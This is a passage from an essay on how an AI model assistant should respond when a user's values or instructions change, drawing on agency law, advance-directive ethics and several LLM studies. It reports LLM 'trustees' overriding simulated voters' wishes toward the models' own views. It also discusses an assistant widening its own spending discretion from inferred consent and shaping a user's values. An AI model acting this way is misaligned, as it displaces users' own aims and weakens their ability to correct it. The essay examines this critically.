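Sometimes the discussion settles nothing, or the user can't say why they feel differently. Lang thinks the adviser should then hold off revising its models. This seemingly cautious rule favors the user's old values in every unresolved case. It is hardest on people whose values have shifted slowly, since they may have no event to point to, and on people who don't argue well. Lang leaves the question of how to treat users with little self-insight, or little capacity for long discussions, to further work.

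A waiting period would be fairer than making Alice convince the assistant that a large change is justified. The assistant could tell her about any doubts it has, ask her to confirm the change the next morning, and then accept her answer even if her reasons didn't convince it. That way, the delay has a fixed end and doesn't last until the assistant is satisfied. One night won't protect her from a decision made during a bad month, so changes that are hard to reverse need a longer wait.

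### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about how far a representative should use their own judgement. A delegate does what the people they represent say they want, and a trustee does what they think is best for those people. In 1774, Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgement for their opinion would be betraying them.

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models vote both as delegates and as trustees. The models voted on behalf of 100 fictional Americans, whose biographies GPT-4o wrote. They voted on ten contested policies, such as increasing immigration, and on five where experts largely agree, such as requiring vaccination for schoolchildren. The study also included a reversed wording of each policy.

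As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. The estimates $u_t$ for each vote were then combined as

$$U(\alpha)=\sum_{t=0}^{5}\alpha^t u_t$$

and the vote with the higher total won. Suppose a yes scores 30 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while a no scores 50 throughout. With $\alpha = 1$, which counts all periods equally, yes wins by 330 to 300. With $\alpha = 0.5$, no wins by about 98 to 88. Some of the prompts used a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.

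The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning a voter. Those views leaned liberal on the contested policies. The table gives the share of votes on those policies that matched the model's own view.

| Model or group of voters | As a delegate | As a trustee favouring the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
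| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Republicans, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independents, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats, all models | 92% | 86% |

The trustees evidently decided that many Republicans would be better off with policies they would have voted against. Poorer voters also lost more influence. Agreement with the model rose from 54 to 76 per cent among those earning under 50,000 dollars, and from 73 to 78 per cent among those earning over 100,000.

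On the five policies with a consensus, the trustees usually moved towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100, and agreement with the experts among Republican voters rose from 68 per cent to 87. GPT-4o mini, however, agreed with the experts slightly less on average as a trustee.

Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed decisions and respect for what people want. Their results are stronger evidence that a trustee departs from what people want than that it makes better-informed decisions. Every model's own view matched the experts' on all five policies, so a trustee that voted for its own opinions would have produced the same results. To show that thinking about long-term interests makes a model wiser, researchers would need policies on which the experts agree with each other but the model disagrees with them. The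 voters were also fictional, so nobody could ask them whether the trustee had served them well.

If Alice's assistant acted as a trustee, it would have to judge whether long dinners with friends are worth a worse test result, and it might present its own opinion as her interest. If it acted as a strict delegate, it would order the burger. Most people who act for others combine the two roles, following instructions about the goal and using their judgement about how to reach it.

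### Ends and means

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, draws the boundary in roughly the same place. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The definition covers only persons, so it serves as a model for Alice's software assistant but doesn't make the assistant her legal agent.

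Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces section 2.02, the rule on authority. An agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent should understand the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would.

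Someone who has to drive a package across the country can therefore buy petrol on the way, but can't sell a house. Similarly, an agent hired to buy rare books can sign the purchase contract. But if the seller bullied the agent's client at school and has added a clause sending any claim over the bullying to private arbitration, the agent has no authority to accept that clause. In a similar real case, a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form, and the court held that he lacked the authority to do so.

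The rule also requires agents to interpret instructions in light of the principal's present wishes, according to *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015). DeMott, who was the Restatement's reporter, describes an agent as an extension of the principal, unlike a trustee of property, who takes the principal's place.

By this rule, Alice's assistant can buy spinach when the shop runs out of lettuce, or switch to recipes that suit her new medicine. It can't decide that friendship now matters more to her than health and reorganise her week to match, because that would replace the objective its authority comes from. If she tells it that her priorities have changed, it can work from the new objective.

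The distinction helps only if the assistant can tell Alice's aims from her habits. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested a related ability. For example, a patient might always pick doctors who explain the options thoroughly, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that understands the patient would recommend a specialist who explains things well over a family doctor who doesn't.

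In the test, a model saw 5, 20 or 40 of a user's choices, in which a value always came with the same surface feature. For example, the user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that puts justice first. The model then had to predict the user's choice between an informal assistant that avoids harm and a formal one that puts justice first.

Nine models released up to April 2025 followed the deeper value only 30 per cent of the time on average, with individual scores between about 23 and 40 per cent. Seeing more examples made no real difference. Explicitly telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average to 33 per cent, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent.

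The models weren't necessarily wrong, because the user's earlier choices fitted both explanations equally well. There is also no human score for comparison, because the people who checked the material already knew which value the user preferred. And a surface feature isn't quite the same as a means. The result still suggests that an assistant might record "family doctors" as what the patient wants, and later treat a change in the patient's real aim as a detail it may adjust. The models did much better when the researchers told them which values the options embodied, so it would be safer for Alice to state her aims than for the assistant to infer them from her orders.

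### Changes the agent helped to cause

Alice might lose interest in her diet because she has thought about her life, or because the assistant has spent a year soothing her. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) begins a series of essays on the view that values are malleable and that only some changes in them are legitimate. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change came about, whatever one thinks of the new values.

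Ammann's test is how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Consider three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts until he enjoys them. He passes the test. Elsa fails it, because she joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley had no opinion of jazz until a recommender system kept showing them videos of it, and they became obsessed within weeks. Their case falls in between, because nobody forced them to watch, but the system served its owner's commercial interests and may have exploited a compulsion.

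The test assumes that people can direct changes in their own values, which isn't obvious. Callard (2018) argues in *The Problem of Self-Creation* that if my new values follow from my old ones, I have only worked out what I already valued, and if they don't, the change seems to be something that happened to me. Callard's answer is that a person can act for the sake of a value they are still acquiring, so that what they do now depends on a value they will hold later. Daniel does this when he goes to concerts for the sake of something in the music that he only partly grasps. Alice could do the same by telling her assistant that she may be too careful about food and asking it to arrange some dinners with friends.

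Even brief conversations with a chatbot may affect someone's values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared people whose chatbot pushed them towards stricter or more lenient moral judgements with a control group. The changes in their judgements lasted for 14 days. In that time, an assistant could mistake its own influence for a change the person made alone, although 14 days is too short to show that anyone's values had changed permanently.

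Consent given after such a change carries less authority, because Alice will approve of the change once she has been soothed, just as Bob will once he has been converted. The classifier that Sharma and colleagues used has a similar weakness, since it counts a changed view as genuine learning if the user has reflected on it and feels that it is theirs. Alice's consent carries more authority if she gives it before the change, or while she can still stop it. An assistant should therefore tell her what change it intends to encourage before it starts, and someone it doesn't influence should ask her later how it went.

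The assistant can't get her consent before every remark, because almost anything it says might affect her a little. Passing on the second doctor's report may change her life, but she can check the report and make up her own mind. Prior consent matters most when the assistant is trying to change what she wants, or when the change would make her easier for it to satisfy.

Ammann accepts that even this limited rule will prevent some good changes. Some may be worth making only if the person can't turn back halfway, like crossing a rope bridge where stopping is dangerous. Under the rule, nobody should press a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process somehow preserved each person's own say.

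### Changes that give the agent more freedom

Suppose Alice has approved 40 of the assistant's purchases in a row, and it concludes that she would like it to spend up to $200 without asking. If it is wrong, it will also have stopped asking the questions that would have given her a chance to correct it. The opposite mistake is much easier to notice, because if the assistant wrongly concludes that she wants to approve everything, she will get needless questions and complain. An agent can therefore reduce its own discretion without permission, but it shouldn't increase it based on an inference.

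The 40 approvals are poor evidence, since she may have given them only because she was tired of being asked. The assistant isn't a neutral judge of them either. It scores better when nobody interrupts it if its training rewards finished tasks, and its developer may earn more when it buys more.

Agency law is strict about consent in comparable situations. As DeMott explains, a principal can authorise an agent in general terms, and this advance consent can bind the principal to a later deal they would rather not have made. But consent to something that would otherwise be disloyal must cover a particular act, or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect. The agent must also deal fairly and disclose every fact that it knows, or should know, would affect the principal's judgement.

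Spending more freely isn't disloyal in itself, but the reason for the rule applies. The party asking for consent has something to gain from it and knows more than the person giving it. "Can I handle your shopping from now on?" is too vague. The assistant could instead ask to spend up to 200 dollars a week on groceries until the end of June, and tell her whether its developer earns a commission.

### Instructions that bind a later self

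Alice originally instructed her agent to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. On DeMott's account, a principal can give new instructions at any time and the agent follows present wishes, so the agent should follow tonight's request for a burger. But under section 2.02, agents must also respect any meaning they know the principal attaches to their words, and Alice has already said what her evening requests mean. A reasonable agent might conclude that she presently wants help resisting the burger, so the rule that agents follow present wishes doesn't settle her case.

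Doctors have a similar problem with advance directives, in which people say how they want to be treated if they later become unable to decide. Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with dementia, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). She is cheerful and enjoys her paintings and peanut butter sandwiches. Suppose that before she developed dementia, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease, and she now has pneumonia.

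Dworkin thinks Margo's doctors should respect the directive. He distinguishes people's interest in pleasant experiences from their critical interests, which concern what would make their life as a whole a good one. Margo still enjoys things but can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her earlier view still has authority.

Rebecca Dresser disagrees with Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argues that people sign directives with little idea of what living with dementia will be like, and nobody has to check that they have understood. Many people also take life as it comes and don't try to shape it into a story that a bad ending could spoil. Finally, the patient is now content, and following her directive would mean letting her die for convictions she no longer has.

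The answer to Dresser is that ignoring the directive would leave people with no say over a stage of life that many of them dread. This answer is stronger the more carefully the person thought about the decision at the time, and it is weak if they only ticked a box in a lawyer's office.

Alice differs from Margo because she can still think about her life as a whole, even when she is tired. Dworkin describes a closer case, in which a Jehovah's Witness signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later weakens and asks for one. When he needs blood, he begs for it. Dworkin doesn't think that respect for the man's autonomy requires anyone to ignore his plea, provided he is still competent. Dresser's objections also favour the present Alice, since she couldn't have known in advance what a year of refusals would be like. On either view, she must be able to cancel her instruction, but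 it doesn't follow that asking for a burger should be enough to cancel it.

The best time to agree on how she can cancel is when she gives the instruction. She might say that she can end it on any morning, without giving a reason, and that it expires after three months unless she renews it. When she asks for the burger tonight, the assistant declines to order it, reminds her how to cancel, and doesn't stop her from ordering it herself. If she has really changed her mind, she loses one dinner, or 20 points by the earlier figures. If the assistant demanded proof, she could lose 20 points every week until she found an argument it accepted.

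The expiry date also resolves the case where the assistant was 97 per cent sure and got no reply. After three months, the restriction ends because Alice said it would, so the assistant doesn't have to rely on its own inference.

A user shouldn't be able to give up entirely the right to cancel an instruction. Parfit's young nobleman tried to do this when he made his wife promise to ignore anything he said later. Lang compares such arrangements to selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill objected to. An assistant is supposed to serve the user's perspective, so the user can't coherently give it the power to disregard that perspective. If an instruction leaves the user no way to cancel it, the assistant should therefore add one and tell the user.

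### Rules for the assistant's role

Alice never set any terms for cancelling her instruction, so her assistant needs defaults, and it can't get them from her preferences alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rely mostly on such defaults. In their view, a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, as a nurse or an accountant meets the standards of their profession, rather than try to match its user's preferences.

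They suggest some of those standards. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain of what someone wants. When a choice is hard because the options can't be compared, it helps the person make an informed decision instead of pretending to know which option is better. It puts someone's deeper values ahead of their immediate requests when the two conflict. It lets those values grow through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people and might refuse to harm them.

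The best argument for fixed standards is that preferences about consultation can drift too. Suppose Alice comes to prefer an assistant that never asks her anything. An assistant that only matched her preferences would stop asking, and would then have no way to learn that she had changed her mind again. A standard for the role could require it to check with her once a year even if she prefers not to be asked. Lang finds a similar limit to personalisation. If users could replace the adviser's theory of how values change, the adviser would have to use the old theory to decide whether to accept the new one, and accepting the new one would undermine that decision.

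For Alice's assistant, the defaults might look like this:

| What seems to have changed | Can the assistant act on it alone? | What it needs from Alice |
|---|---|---|
| She likes spinach better than lettuce | Yes | Nothing, but she can correct it |
| She wants to approve more purchases herself | Yes | Nothing |
| She wants it to spend more without asking | No | Consent to a stated limit, with an end date |
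| Friends now matter more to her than test results | No | Her own statement, confirmed after a wait |
| She has a new outlook that it encouraged | No | Consent beforehand and a way to stop |
| She no longer wants her restriction | No | Cancellation on agreed terms, or expiry |

Developers could probably train a model to follow rules like these. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who rate answers for RLHF mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it. So this training already teaches standards for a role, though researchers describe it as learning preferences. An assistant would still have to learn what each user likes, but separately from learning how to treat them.

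But an assistant that follows standards for its role and lets values change only in "normatively acceptable" ways still needs an account of which ways those are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious where to draw the line. They want everyone affected to negotiate the standards. Until that happens, developers will write them, and a developer may profit from a standard that lets its assistant do more without asking. The people who write or apply the standards could also mistake their own views for good assistance, as the simulated trustees may have done with voters.

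A single assistant can also have several roles. We would expect a diet coach to argue with Alice about the burger and a waiter to bring it. She has asked her assistant to be both, and only she can decide which role comes first when they conflict.
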